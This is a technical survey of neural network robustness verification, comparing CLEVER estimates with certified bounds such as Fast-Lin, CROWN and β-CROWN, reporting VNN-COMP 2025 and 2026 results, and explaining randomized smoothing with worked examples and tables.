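On the two small networks, CLEVER's average is 55% and 56% of the exact distance, while Fast-Lin's is 40% and 34%. The estimated and certified bounds are much further apart on the 4×[1024] network, where the attack distance is 1.6 times CLEVER's average but 13 times CROWN's. The Fast-Lin paper covers eight MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and CLEVER's average is within about a factor of two of the attack distance on all of them.

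Some CLEVER scores can exceed the exact distance for their image even when the average score is below the average exact distance. Suppose two images have exact distances of 0.04 and 0.12 and CLEVER scores of 0.06 and 0.03. The average score, 0.045, is below the average distance, 0.08, but the first score is 50% too high. The averages in the table therefore don't show how many of the 100 scores were too high. Fast-Lin and CROWN bounds are never too high, because the proof covers each image separately.

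Certified bounds are sometimes larger than CLEVER estimates. For the 2×[20] network in the 2-norm, the best certified bound averaged 0.918, compared with 0.843 for CLEVER. Computing that certified bound required solving linear programs for every neuron, which was infeasible for the networks with 1,024 neurons per layer.

### The same theorem with a proved constant

CLEVER and CROWN use different theorems, and only CROWN's bound is proved. Fast-Lip helps separate the effects of these two differences because it uses CLEVER's theorem, margin/L, with a proved upper bound on L. On the 4×[1024] network, its average certified bound was 0.0026, a thirtieth of CLEVER's 0.0793. That factor of 30 comes from the two methods' different values of L, so the theorem can't be the reason CLEVER's numbers are so much larger than the certified ones.

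Some of that factor comes from Fast-Lip's overestimate of L, and some may come from CLEVER's underestimate. Without the exact constant for this network, we can't tell how much each contributes. On the small MNIST networks where Jordan and Dimakis computed L exactly, the two errors together accounted for a factor of only 2.6.

Fast-Lip bounds the gradient one entry at a time. In a network with one hidden layer, the derivative of the margin with respect to input k is

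Σ vᵢ sᵢ wᵢₖ,

where wᵢₖ is the weight from input k to neuron i, vᵢ is the weight from neuron i to the margin, and sᵢ is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The neuron ranges fix sᵢ for every stable neuron. For the unstable ones, Fast-Lip assumes the worst activation pattern. The sum is highest when the neurons with positive products vᵢwᵢₖ are on and the rest are off, and lowest in the opposite case. This avoids going through the patterns one by one. With more layers, Fast-Lip repeats the step layer by layer, carrying an interval for each derivative. It then takes the largest absolute value of each entry and computes the dual norm of the resulting vector.

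The example network at radius 2 shows what this loses. The neuron that receives b₂ is stable there, and the other three can switch. The derivative of f with respect to z₁ is 2 if b₁ is off and −6 if it is on. With respect to z₂, it is 1 if b₁ is off and 5 if it is on. The derivative with respect to the input v is the first of these (if a₁ is on) plus four times the second (if a₂ is on), so Fast-Lip's upper limit is 2 + 4·5 = 22. No input reaches this limit, because the 2 requires b₁ to be off and the 5 requires it to be on. The true maximum is 14. The derivative with respect to u can reach −27, as Fast-Lip finds, so Fast-Lip bounds the gradient's 1-norm by 27 + 22 = 49, while the true maximum is 41. This reduces the certified distance from 6/41 (0.146) to 6/49 (0.122).

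Starting from the input instead gives 53. Weng and colleagues recommend starting from the output because it is faster, as a classifier usually has far fewer outputs than inputs.

Treating each entry separately can give a weaker bound than ignoring the activation patterns. On the 4×[1024] network in the 2-norm, Fast-Lip certified 0.065, while the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants gave 0.177. The 2-norm of a weight matrix accounts for cancellation among its entries, and Fast-Lip's intervals discard much of that cancellation.

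### Why certified bounds loosen with depth

For each of the larger networks, the next table gives the average attack distance divided by each method's average bound, again in the max norm. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two averages are equal.

| Network | CLEVER | Fast-Lin | Fast-Lip |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×[1024] | 1.8 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| MNIST 3×[1024] | 2.1 | 6.7 | 12 |
| MNIST 4×[1024] | 1.6 | 16 | 49 |
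| CIFAR-10 5×[2048] | 1.6 | 14 | 78 |
| CIFAR-10 6×[2048] | 1.4 | 21 | about 270 |
| CIFAR-10 7×[1024] | 1.9 | 16 | about 270 |

The attack distances on the three MNIST networks range only from 0.129 to 0.148, while Fast-Lin's bound falls from 0.031 to 0.008 as depth increases from two to four layers. CLEVER's ratio shows no such trend. CLEVER samples gradients of the real network, which backpropagation computes exactly at any depth.

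Relaxation errors compound from layer to layer. For an unstable ReLU with input range l to h, the gap between the true output and the chord that bounds it from above is largest at zero, where it equals h|l|/(h + |l|). A range from −1 to 1 gives a gap of 0.5, and a range twice as wide gives a gap of 1. The gaps in one layer widen the computed ranges in the next, which makes the gaps there larger too. Wider ranges can also make stable neurons appear unstable. If a neuron's input actually lies between 0.1 and 1, the ReLU needs no relaxation, but a computed range from −0.2 to 1.3 forces one. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) states that the error can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

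A second loss arises because CROWN relaxes each neuron separately. If two neurons receive y and −y, with y between −1 and 1, the first output minus the second always equals y. At y = 0, however, the relaxations allow each output to range from 0 to 0.5, so the difference can range from −0.5 to 0.5. If a later layer subtracts one output from the other, CROWN's bounds must include values that the network never produces.

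The training method matters as well as depth. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images that an attack has altered, raised Fast-Lin's average bound for a 4×[1024] network from 0.008 to 0.112. Part of this increase probably comes from greater robustness and part from a tighter bound.

### The convex relaxation barrier

CROWN keeps only one lower line for each unstable ReLU, although the lines 0 and y are both valid lower bounds. Together with the chord, the two lines form a triangle, the tightest convex region around a single ReLU on a given range. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested how much better a verifier could do with the full triangle. They showed that CROWN, Fast-Lin, DeepPoly and several other methods solve some version of the same relaxed problem, and that none can give a tighter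 bound than its exact solution. They also proved that dual formulations have the same limit.

Their method LP-ALL computes this limit by solving linear programs for the lower and upper ends of every hidden neuron's range, then one for each rival class. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. For comparison, LP-GREEDY uses Wong and Kolter's version of the Fast-Lin procedure. The upper bounds come from projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks. The table gives average max-norm distances for ten MNIST images on some of the fully connected networks.

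| Hidden layers | Training | LP-GREEDY | LP-ALL | PGD | PGD / LP-ALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 neurons | normal | 0.0142 | 0.0158 | 0.0281 | 1.8 |
| 9 of 100 neurons | normal | 0.0114 | 0.0142 | 0.0314 | 2.2 |
| 9 of 500 neurons | normal | 0.0126 | 0.0168 | 0.0458 | 2.7 |
| 2 of 100 neurons | adversarial | 0.0417 | 0.0438 | 0.0812 | 1.9 |
| 9 of 100 neurons | adversarial | 0.0194 | 0.0254 | 0.0946 | 3.7 |
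| 9 of 500 neurons | adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 | 4.5 |

Solving the relaxed problem exactly raised the average certified distance by at most 43% on any of the MNIST networks. For normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks, the PGD distances were still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified ones. On CIFAR-10, they were 1.5 to 2 times as large. The gap was smaller for MNIST networks trained to minimise the relaxation's error bound. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It does not apply to CLEVER, which does not use a relaxation, or to certified methods that bound the Lipschitz constant.

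A large PGD distance could also mean that the attack is weak. To check this, Salman and colleagues used mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), the exact technique behind LipMIP, with a one-hour limit per solver run. They measured the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after some change within ε.

For an adversarially trained network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ε = 0.1, PGD gave a lower bound of 15.9% on the robust error, and LP-ALL gave an upper bound of 61.6%. MILP narrowed this interval to 16.3%–34.4%, so the relaxation accounts for at least 27 of the 46 percentage points between PGD and LP-ALL. For a normally trained network of the same shape and ε = 0.02, it accounts for at least 13 of 16 points. These results agree with the Reluplex comparison, where the exact distance was also much closer to the attack distance than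 to the certified bound. On deeper networks, loose certified bounds probably also explain most of the gap, but MILP and Reluplex are too slow to confirm this.

### Relaxing several neurons together

A small network shows what a verifier can gain by using more information about each neuron. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, write the larger of two inputs as

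max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0),

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The ReLU receives a value between −1 and 1, so its chord is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding x₂ gives an upper bound of (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. The chord depends only on the difference x₁ − x₂. A verifier that also keeps track of x₂ can use the fact that the ReLU's output never exceeds 1 − x₂. Adding x₂ to that gives exactly 1.

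*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives inequalities of this kind by relaxing each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. The relaxation still handles one neuron at a time, but it uses the individual inputs to the sum instead of only the total. In the paper's experiments, a fast algorithm based on these inequalities outperformed the best possible method limited to triangle relaxations.

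Other methods relax groups of neurons together. The first, k-ReLU, computes the tightest convex region around the inputs and outputs of up to k unstable neurons. In the example above, k-ReLU still gives 1.5 because the network has only one unstable neuron. Computing these regions exactly is so slow that k-ReLU can use only a few small groups.

PRIMA, the method of Müller and colleagues, approximates the regions and can process up to 100 times as many groups. It forms overlapping groups of typically three to five neurons and encloses the possible inputs to each group in a polytope, a region with flat sides. It splits the polytope according to the sign of each input, so that every ReLU is linear on each piece, and computes a convex region that contains all the pieces. PRIMA adds the resulting inequalities to a linear program for the whole network. It verified up to 14% more images than earlier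 methods on ReLU networks, up to 30% more on sigmoid networks, and up to 34% more on tanh networks. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) later used the same kind of constraints inside an exact search.

Larger groups cannot fully remove the barrier. Mao and colleagues prove that even the tightest convex relaxation of all the neurons in a layer together can be wrong by any amount. In their example, the first layer's outputs (u₁, u₂) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Any convex region that contains the first two points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum is 1, but the relaxation cannot give a lower bound above 0. Scaling up the output weights makes the error as large as one likes.

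Relaxing several layers together fails for a similar reason unless the relaxation spans the entire network, since one can separate the two parts with layers that pass their inputs on unchanged. Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier, and they have checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean. They also prove that every continuous piecewise linear function has some ReLU network for which the layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation is exact, whereas no network for the two-input maximum makes the single-neuron triangle relaxation exact. However, their construction uses the exact bounds of the function, so it doesn't give a practical way to compute them.

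The extra computation is still an obstacle. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, added joint constraints to Marabou, an exact verifier that normally uses DeepPoly's single-neuron bounds. They tested three versions on 344 robustness questions about MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes per question. The standard version settled 202. A version that computed joint constraints for nearly all unstable neurons settled only 94, because the constraints took so long to compute. The third version computed them for only two or three neurons in one layer, selected using scores adapted from a rule for choosing which neuron to split. It settled 301, averaging 619 seconds per settled question, compared with 751 for the standard version.

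The best number of joint constraints depends on the network. On a network that combined ReLU, multiplication and softmax, constraints on nearly all neurons settled all 36 questions, while the selective version settled 29 and the standard one 10. On a network with eight layers of 100 neurons and leaky ReLU activations, which have a small positive slope for negative inputs, constraints on nearly all neurons settled none of the 100 questions, while the selective version settled 98 and the standard one 33.

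## How CROWN is extended to give exact answers

A complete verifier closes the gap left by CROWN's relaxation by dividing the problem into cases until it can settle each one. It then either proves that the margin stays positive throughout the ball or returns a counterexample, an input at which the margin is not positive. In practice, the verifier may run out of time before settling every case, leaving it unknown whether the network is robust.

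### Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

The first exact solvers adapted general-purpose methods. Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, allows their values to violate the ReLU function at first, and corrects the violations one at a time. If corrections to a neuron keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem into a case where the neuron is on and a case where it is off.

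Its main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original solving times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. At VNN-COMP 2025, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

Mixed-integer programming describes the same cases with 0-or-1 variables. For an unstable neuron with input y between l and h and output z, let s be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Four inequalities then describe the ReLU exactly:

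z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ hs, z ≤ y − l(1 − s).

With s = 1 the inequalities force z = y, and with s = 0 they force z = 0. The solver first lets s take any value from 0 to 1. Eliminating s from the last two inequalities gives z ≤ h(y − l)/(h − l), which is CROWN's chord, so this first step solves the triangle relaxation. It then fixes the s variables one after another. Marzari and colleagues used such a solver to find the exact minimum of −33 on the example network at radius 2.

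Both methods solve linear programs as they work through the cases, and linear-programming solvers are hard to run in parallel on a graphics card.

### Branch and bound with CROWN's bounds

Branch and bound needs a lower bound for each case, which CROWN can compute. If the bound for the whole ball is positive, the verifier is done. Otherwise it picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into one case where the neuron is on and one where it is off, and bounds each. It drops every case with a positive bound and splits the others again.

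The example network needs only one split at radius 0.341, just below the exact distance of 14/41. CROWN's bound there is about −0.03, which doesn't settle whether the network is robust. If the first-layer neuron that receives a₁ is on, the bound becomes 14 − 41ε, or 0.019. If the neuron is off, b₁ is negative and f equals a₂, which is at least 4 − 7ε, or 1.6. The bound is positive in both cases, so the network is robust at this radius. The same two cases work for every radius from 1/3 up to 14/41, so a single split raises CROWN's certified radius from 0.3403 to the exact distance.

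### α-CROWN: optimising the lower slopes

Any lower slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so α-CROWN optimizes the slopes by gradient ascent on the final bound and can stop at any point.

At radius 2, with interval ranges for the hidden neurons, the example network has one free slope, that of the neuron that receives a₂. CROWN's bound on f is

−42 + 16.5α for α up to 7/88, and −38.5 − 27.5α above that.

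The maximum, −40.69, is at α = 7/88.

α-CROWN can also optimise the slopes that determine the hidden ranges. Interval arithmetic gives 28 as the upper limit for b₁. Treating b₁ as the output and setting the slope for a₂ to 7/24 lowers this limit to 24.5, and the bound on f then rises to −36.75. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that verifiers based on linear programming usually fix the hidden ranges in advance. With fixed ranges, the best slopes only match the linear program, which here gives −40.69, so optimising the ranges as well can beat it.

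A network with L layers of d neurons has on the order of L²d² slopes if every hidden neuron has its own set. Wang and colleagues share the slopes among the neurons of a layer, which reduces the number to about L²d.

### β-CROWN: enforcing the splits

After a split, CROWN can treat the split neuron as stable and recompute the ranges in later layers. But it still minimises the final linear function over the whole ball, including inputs that belong to the other case.

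Suppose the neuron that receives a₂ is off. Then b₁ = 4z₁ and b₂ = 2z₁, neither of which can be negative, so f = −8z₁ + 2z₁ = −6z₁. Only a₁ still needs its chord, which gives

f ≥ −3.5(a₁ + 5) = −21 − 7u − 3.5v.

The minimum over the square is −42, at the corner u = v = 2. But a₂ equals 6 there, so the corner belongs to the other case.

β-CROWN adds βa₂ to the linear function, where the multiplier β is zero or positive. For inputs in the present case, a₂ is negative and the new term can only lower the function, so it remains a valid lower bound. At the corner, where a₂ is positive, the term raises it. The minimum is now −42 + 6β for β up to 7/8 and −28 − 10β above that, so the best multiplier is 7/8 and the bound is −36.75. What remains is the error of the chord over a₁, which gives 6.125 at the input (2, 1.5), where a₁ is really 5.5.

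Splitting on a₁ as well removes this error. If its neuron is off, f is 0. If it is on, f = −6a₁ and no relaxation remains. Without a multiplier, the minimum over the square would still be −42, but β = 3/2 raises it to −33, the exact value. CROWN with splitting alone is therefore not complete, since its bound can stay too low even after every neuron has been split.

In the other case, a₂ is at least 0, and β-CROWN subtracts βa₂ instead. The neuron passes a₂ through unchanged, so its slope is fixed at 1. Without the βa₂ term, the bound is −66. Setting β to 2.53 raises it to −40.69, and further splits raise it to −33 in this case too.

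In deeper networks, each split neuron has its own multiplier, and the backward pass adds the extra term when it reaches that neuron's layer. Setting all multipliers to zero gives plain CROWN. Gradient ascent finds good values for the multipliers, as it does for the slopes, and any non-negative values give a valid bound.

The multipliers also help detect cases that contain no input. If a case requires a quantity to be negative, but that quantity is at least 1 everywhere in the ball, the extra term adds at least β to the bound. The bound then grows without limit as β increases. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

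### Choosing the neuron to split

The order of the splits affects the number of cases. With optimised slopes and ranges, splitting the example network on a₁ first immediately gives exact bounds, −33 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Starting with a₂ takes more splits.

A common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would improve the bound and splits the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) computes actual bounds for the few best candidates before choosing. Wang and colleagues tested both rules on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 questions per network and a limit of one hour per question. The table gives average times and the share of questions that timed out.

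| Method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet (mixed-integer programming) | 2,850 s, 68% | 2,418 s, 46% | 2,302 s, 40% |
| Linear programs with BaBSR | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
| Fast-and-Complete (no multipliers) | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| β-CROWN with BaBSR | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6.1 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN with FSB | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% |

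Most of the gain over linear programming comes from speed. On the base network with BaBSR, β-CROWN processed about 510,000 branches per question on average, compared with 1,021 for the linear programs, and took a tenth of the time. That is about 2,250 branches per second instead of one every two seconds. Part of this speedup is due to hardware, because only β-CROWN ran on a graphics card.

### Cutting planes and clipping

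A cutting plane is a linear inequality that every real input satisfies but that some points of the relaxation violate. In the example network, b₁ = 4z₁ − 2z₂ can be positive only if z₁ is, so t ≤ s, where s and t are the on/off variables of the neurons that receive a₁ and b₁. The relaxed solution that gives the bound of −40.69 has s = 0.875 and t = 0.945, which violates this inequality. Adding the inequality to the relaxation raises the bound to −40.29.

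GCP-CROWN adds such inequalities to bound propagation and gives each one a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for splits. A later method, BICCOS, infers new cuts from the branch-and-bound search. The current verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines all these techniques. For smaller networks, it can also pass α-CROWN's ranges for the hidden neurons to a mixed-integer solver, because tighter ranges also tighten the solver's relaxation.

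The main addition for 2025 was Clip-and-Verify, which uses the constraints in a case to cut away parts of the input region and tighten the hidden ranges. On the example network, a₂ < 0 means 4v < 3u − 4. Since u is at most 2, v must be below 0.5. In the reduced region a₁ is at most 5.5, so f = −6z₁ is at least −33. Clipping thus gives the exact value without the second split. The α,β-CROWN team reports, in the summary that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, that the method more than halved both problem size and running time when verifying stability functions for neural controllers.

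### Why the number of cases can explode

With k unstable neurons there can be 2^k on/off patterns. Branch and bound avoids most of them when it can settle cases early, but on some networks it can't. Take m inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the margin

g = 1 + Σ [max(yᵢ, 0) − max(−yᵢ, 0) − yᵢ].

Every bracket is zero, so the margin is 1 everywhere. But CROWN relaxes the two ReLUs in a bracket separately, which loses 1/2 per bracket even with the best slopes, so the bound is 1 − m/2. Splitting on the sign of one input recovers only the 1/2 for that input. Every path of the search therefore needs m − 1 splits before the bound becomes positive, and the search ends with 2^(m−1) cases. For m = 40, that is about 550 billion cases, which would take nearly eight years at 2,250 per second.

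Cutting planes solve this problem easily. The equation max(y, 0) − max(−y, 0) = y holds for every y, and adding it for each of the 40 inputs gives the exact margin with no splits. No known method finds such useful cuts for every network, and the hardness results make such a method unlikely. Trained networks are often much easier to verify than this example. On the deep CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN with FSB needed 41 branches on average.

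### How much of CROWN's gap the search closes

A verifier that stops early can still return the lowest bound among its open cases, which is a valid bound for the whole ball. Wang and colleagues used β-CROWN this way on 1,000 images per network. The table gives the percentage of images that each method proved robust, and its last column gives the upper limit set by PGD attacks.

| Network | CROWN | PRIMA | β-CROWN with FSB | Upper limit |
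|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5×100 | 16.0 | 51.0 | 69.9 | 84.2 |
| MNIST, 8×200 | 25.9 | 62.4 | 73.5 | 91.1 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 15.8 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 35.9 | 44.6 | 46.3 | 48.1 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 42.1 | 48.3 | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

On the small convolutional MNIST network, CROWN's result and the attack's differed by 57.4 percentage points. The search closed 56.9 of those points by proving the images robust, taking an average of seven seconds per image, so nearly all of CROWN's failures there came from loose bounds rather than a lack of robustness in the network. On the two fully connected MNIST networks, the search left 14 to 18 points undecided, even though a mixed-integer solver had first tightened some of the hidden ranges.

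Semidefinite programming can give tighter relaxations than linear bounds, but it was far slower than β-CROWN. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, it proved 43.4% of 200 images robust and took more than 20 hours per image. β-CROWN proved 70.5% robust and took 21 seconds per image.

### VNN-COMP 2025

Eight teams entered the 2025 competition and one withdrew. The regular track had 16 benchmarks that at least half of the participants had voted for, and the extended track had nine. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others receive a proportional share, so the maximum score in the regular track was 1,600.

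Kaulen and colleagues scored the results twice because some counterexamples worked on one machine and narrowly failed on another. The strict rule required a replayed counterexample to violate the property exactly, while the tolerant rule allowed a discrepancy of one millionth. The table shows how many of the 2,699 questions were settled under the strict rule.

| Tool | Score, strict | Score, tolerant | Settled | Wrong, strict | Wrong, tolerant |
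|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox had by far the most wrong answers. It samples the network's outputs, refines the most extreme ones by local optimisation, and declares a property true if the resulting range contains no violation. Like CLEVER, it can miss the true extreme value. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers with only 30 inputs, it declared 816 regions safe, and 403 of those answers were wrong under the tolerant rule.

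α,β-CROWN left 124 questions open in the regular track: 71 on CIFAR-100, 27 on small image classifiers with deliberately short time limits, 25 on TinyImageNet and one on indoor camera images. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet questions had a limit of 100 seconds each and the sentence classifiers 20 seconds, while all the questions of a benchmark together could take up to six hours.

Network size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. In the extended track, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about VGGNet-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of these allowed changes to only a single pixel. It settled 125 of 200 questions about vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

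The α,β-CROWN team proposed four of the 16 regular benchmarks, including CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, so the choice of problems may have favored its methods somewhat. The team removed images that plain CROWN could verify from those two, which makes them harder than a random selection of images.

### VNN-COMP 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next edition, whose results the organisers presented in Lisbon on July 24, 2026. The regular track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions, and the final ranking lists 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 of 2,400 points. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94%, and had one answer counted as incorrect.

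Vibecheck, a new tool, came second with 2,278.6 points. It settled 3,108 questions and gave no incorrect answers. Its two developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. It combines α-CROWN-style slope optimisation with mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics cards. PyRAT settled 2,679 questions and NeuralSAT 2,637, but NeuralSAT gave 94 incorrect answers.

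The number of incorrect answers may be too low, because the organisers can usually refute a claim of robustness only if some tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT declared all 200 inputs robust, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT received full marks because nobody had a counterexample, which doesn't prove that all its answers were correct.

One entry, SuperSimple, shows how much CROWN can prove without case splitting. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of them settles the question. On a machine without a graphics card, it settled 1,551 questions, 1,007 by finding counterexamples and 544 by proving the property. α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties. SuperSimple proved 120 properties on a malware classification benchmark, where α,β-CROWN proved 121, but none on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127.

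Timeouts remain common even for networks trained to be easy to certify. For a new benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six such networks, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, or 5%. The timeout rate was 14% for a wide seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with a max-norm radius of 2/255, compared with 7% for a narrower version.

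## Sampling methods that state an error probability

A random sample can support a claim with a known chance of error if the claim concerns a share of the inputs and not the most extreme one. Suppose a tester draws n points uniformly from the perturbation ball and the network gives all of them the original class. If the share of the ball that keeps the class were below R, this would happen with probability below Rⁿ. The tester can therefore claim with confidence ψ that the share is at least R, as long as

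n ≥ ln(1 − ψ)/ln(R).

A confidence of 99% and a share of 99.9% require 4,603 points, regardless of the network's size or number of inputs. CLEVER has no comparable formula, because the steepest slope can occur in an arbitrarily small part of the ball.

But the claim does not cover the rest of the ball. At radius 0.35, it is true of the example network because only about one point in 3,000 changes the class, but the network is not robust because such points exist.

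### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing changes the classifier so that a share of perturbed inputs can be used to derive a worst-case guarantee. The original network f, the base classifier, labels many copies of the input x, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give such a copy. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives a guaranteed radius for g and proves that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the class probabilities alone.

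If there are two classes, A and B, let p be the probability that f assigns class A to a noisy copy of x, with p above 1/2. When an attacker shifts the input by δ, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by δ too. Since only p is known about f, the proof uses the worst case, which is the f whose probability of class A falls most under the shift. This f assigns class B to the points whose likelihood rises by the largest factor. For two Gaussians of equal spread, the likelihood ratio depends only on the position along δ, so the worst-case boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to δ.

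Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For class A to have probability p around x, the plane must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The shift brings the center of the cloud closer to it by ‖δ‖, so the probability of class A becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above 1/2, and g keeps its class, as long as

‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.163. The same formula works for more than two classes if one treats all the other classes as B. The proof assumes nothing about the architecture of f or the steepness of its margin. The radius is measured in the 2-norm, and a 2-norm ball contains a max-norm ball whose radius is smaller by a factor of √d for d inputs. A 2-norm radius of 0.5 on ImageNet therefore guarantees a max-norm radius of only about 0.0013.

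### The confidence bound on p

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure guesses the top class from 100 noisy copies of the input, then counts how many of 100,000 new copies the network classifies the same way. This count follows a binomial distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson method can turn it into a lower bound on p that is too high with probability at most α. If the bound is above 1/2, the procedure uses it in the radius formula. Otherwise, it abstains.

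For example, if 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p for α = 0.001 is about 0.989. With σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 1.145, less than 2% smaller than it would be if p were known to be exactly 0.99.

If all n copies agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), because a class with that probability would win every copy with probability exactly α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 this is 0.99993, and the certified radius is

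σΦ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.8σ.

No input can get a larger radius from this many samples, even if f returns the same class everywhere. Ten times as many samples raise the limit only to about 4.3σ.

The error probability applies to each certificate separately, so among 10,000 certificates with α = 0.001, up to ten could be wrong on average. *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a deterministic alternative based on Lipschitz constants, objects that even 0.1% is too much for security-critical uses, and that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image. The error probability is fairly easy to reduce. When all copies agree, the number of samples needed for a given radius grows only with ln(1/α), so reducing the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the number of samples. However, smoothing still needs many network runs per image.

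### What the guarantee covers

Apart from this chance of error, the certificate covers every perturbation within the radius. It works on the earlier example with 3,072 inputs, where CLEVER's score was 5 and the true distance was 0.594. Noise with σ = 0.5 has standard deviation 0.5 along the critical direction, so about 12% of the noisy copies change class, and a typical run certifies a radius of about 0.586. The boundary in this example is a flat plane, for which Cohen and colleagues prove that g and f always agree and that the formula gives the true distance when p is exact.

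For other boundaries, g and f can differ greatly. Suppose f gives the wrong class only in a thin slab, at distances between 0.010 and 0.011 from x along one direction. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy lands in the slab with probability about 0.0008, so p is 0.9992 and the formula gives a radius of about 1.58 for g. An attacker can still change the class f assigns with a perturbation of about 0.01, so the certificate, though correct for g, would mislead anyone who deployed f.

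In the same example, g keeps its class at every distance, because no shift brings more than 0.08% of the copies into the slab. The formula's bound can therefore be far too low even for g, since it uses only p and must hold for the worst f with that p.

Users also have to run the smoothed classifier, which classifies many noisy copies of the input for each prediction. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 copies and 110 seconds for a certificate. At α = 0.001, the classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions by changing an input so that the two leading classes are almost equally likely.

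The base classifier has to recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. With a ResNet-50, they certified the correct class for 49% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, choosing the best noise level σ for each radius. More noise permits larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. Accuracy on unattacked images fell from 67% at the σ chosen for radius 0.5 to 44% at the σ chosen for radius 3.0.

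### Newer smoothing methods

Denoised smoothing removes the noise before classification instead of training the classifier on noise, and pretrained diffusion models do this well. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) builds on this approach. Earlier work usually fixed σ for all inputs, but the paper proves that σ can vary between inputs as long as it is constant within the certified ball. One smoothed model chooses σ and certifies that the choice stays the same within some radius, and a second smoothed model classifies the image with that σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' certified radii.

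Either certificate can fail, so each is allowed an error probability of α/2, which keeps the total at or below α. Halving α lowers the limit on the certified radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.79σ for α = 0.001 and 100,000 samples. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report relative gains over earlier input-dependent methods of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, using about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. On ImageNet, they report gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

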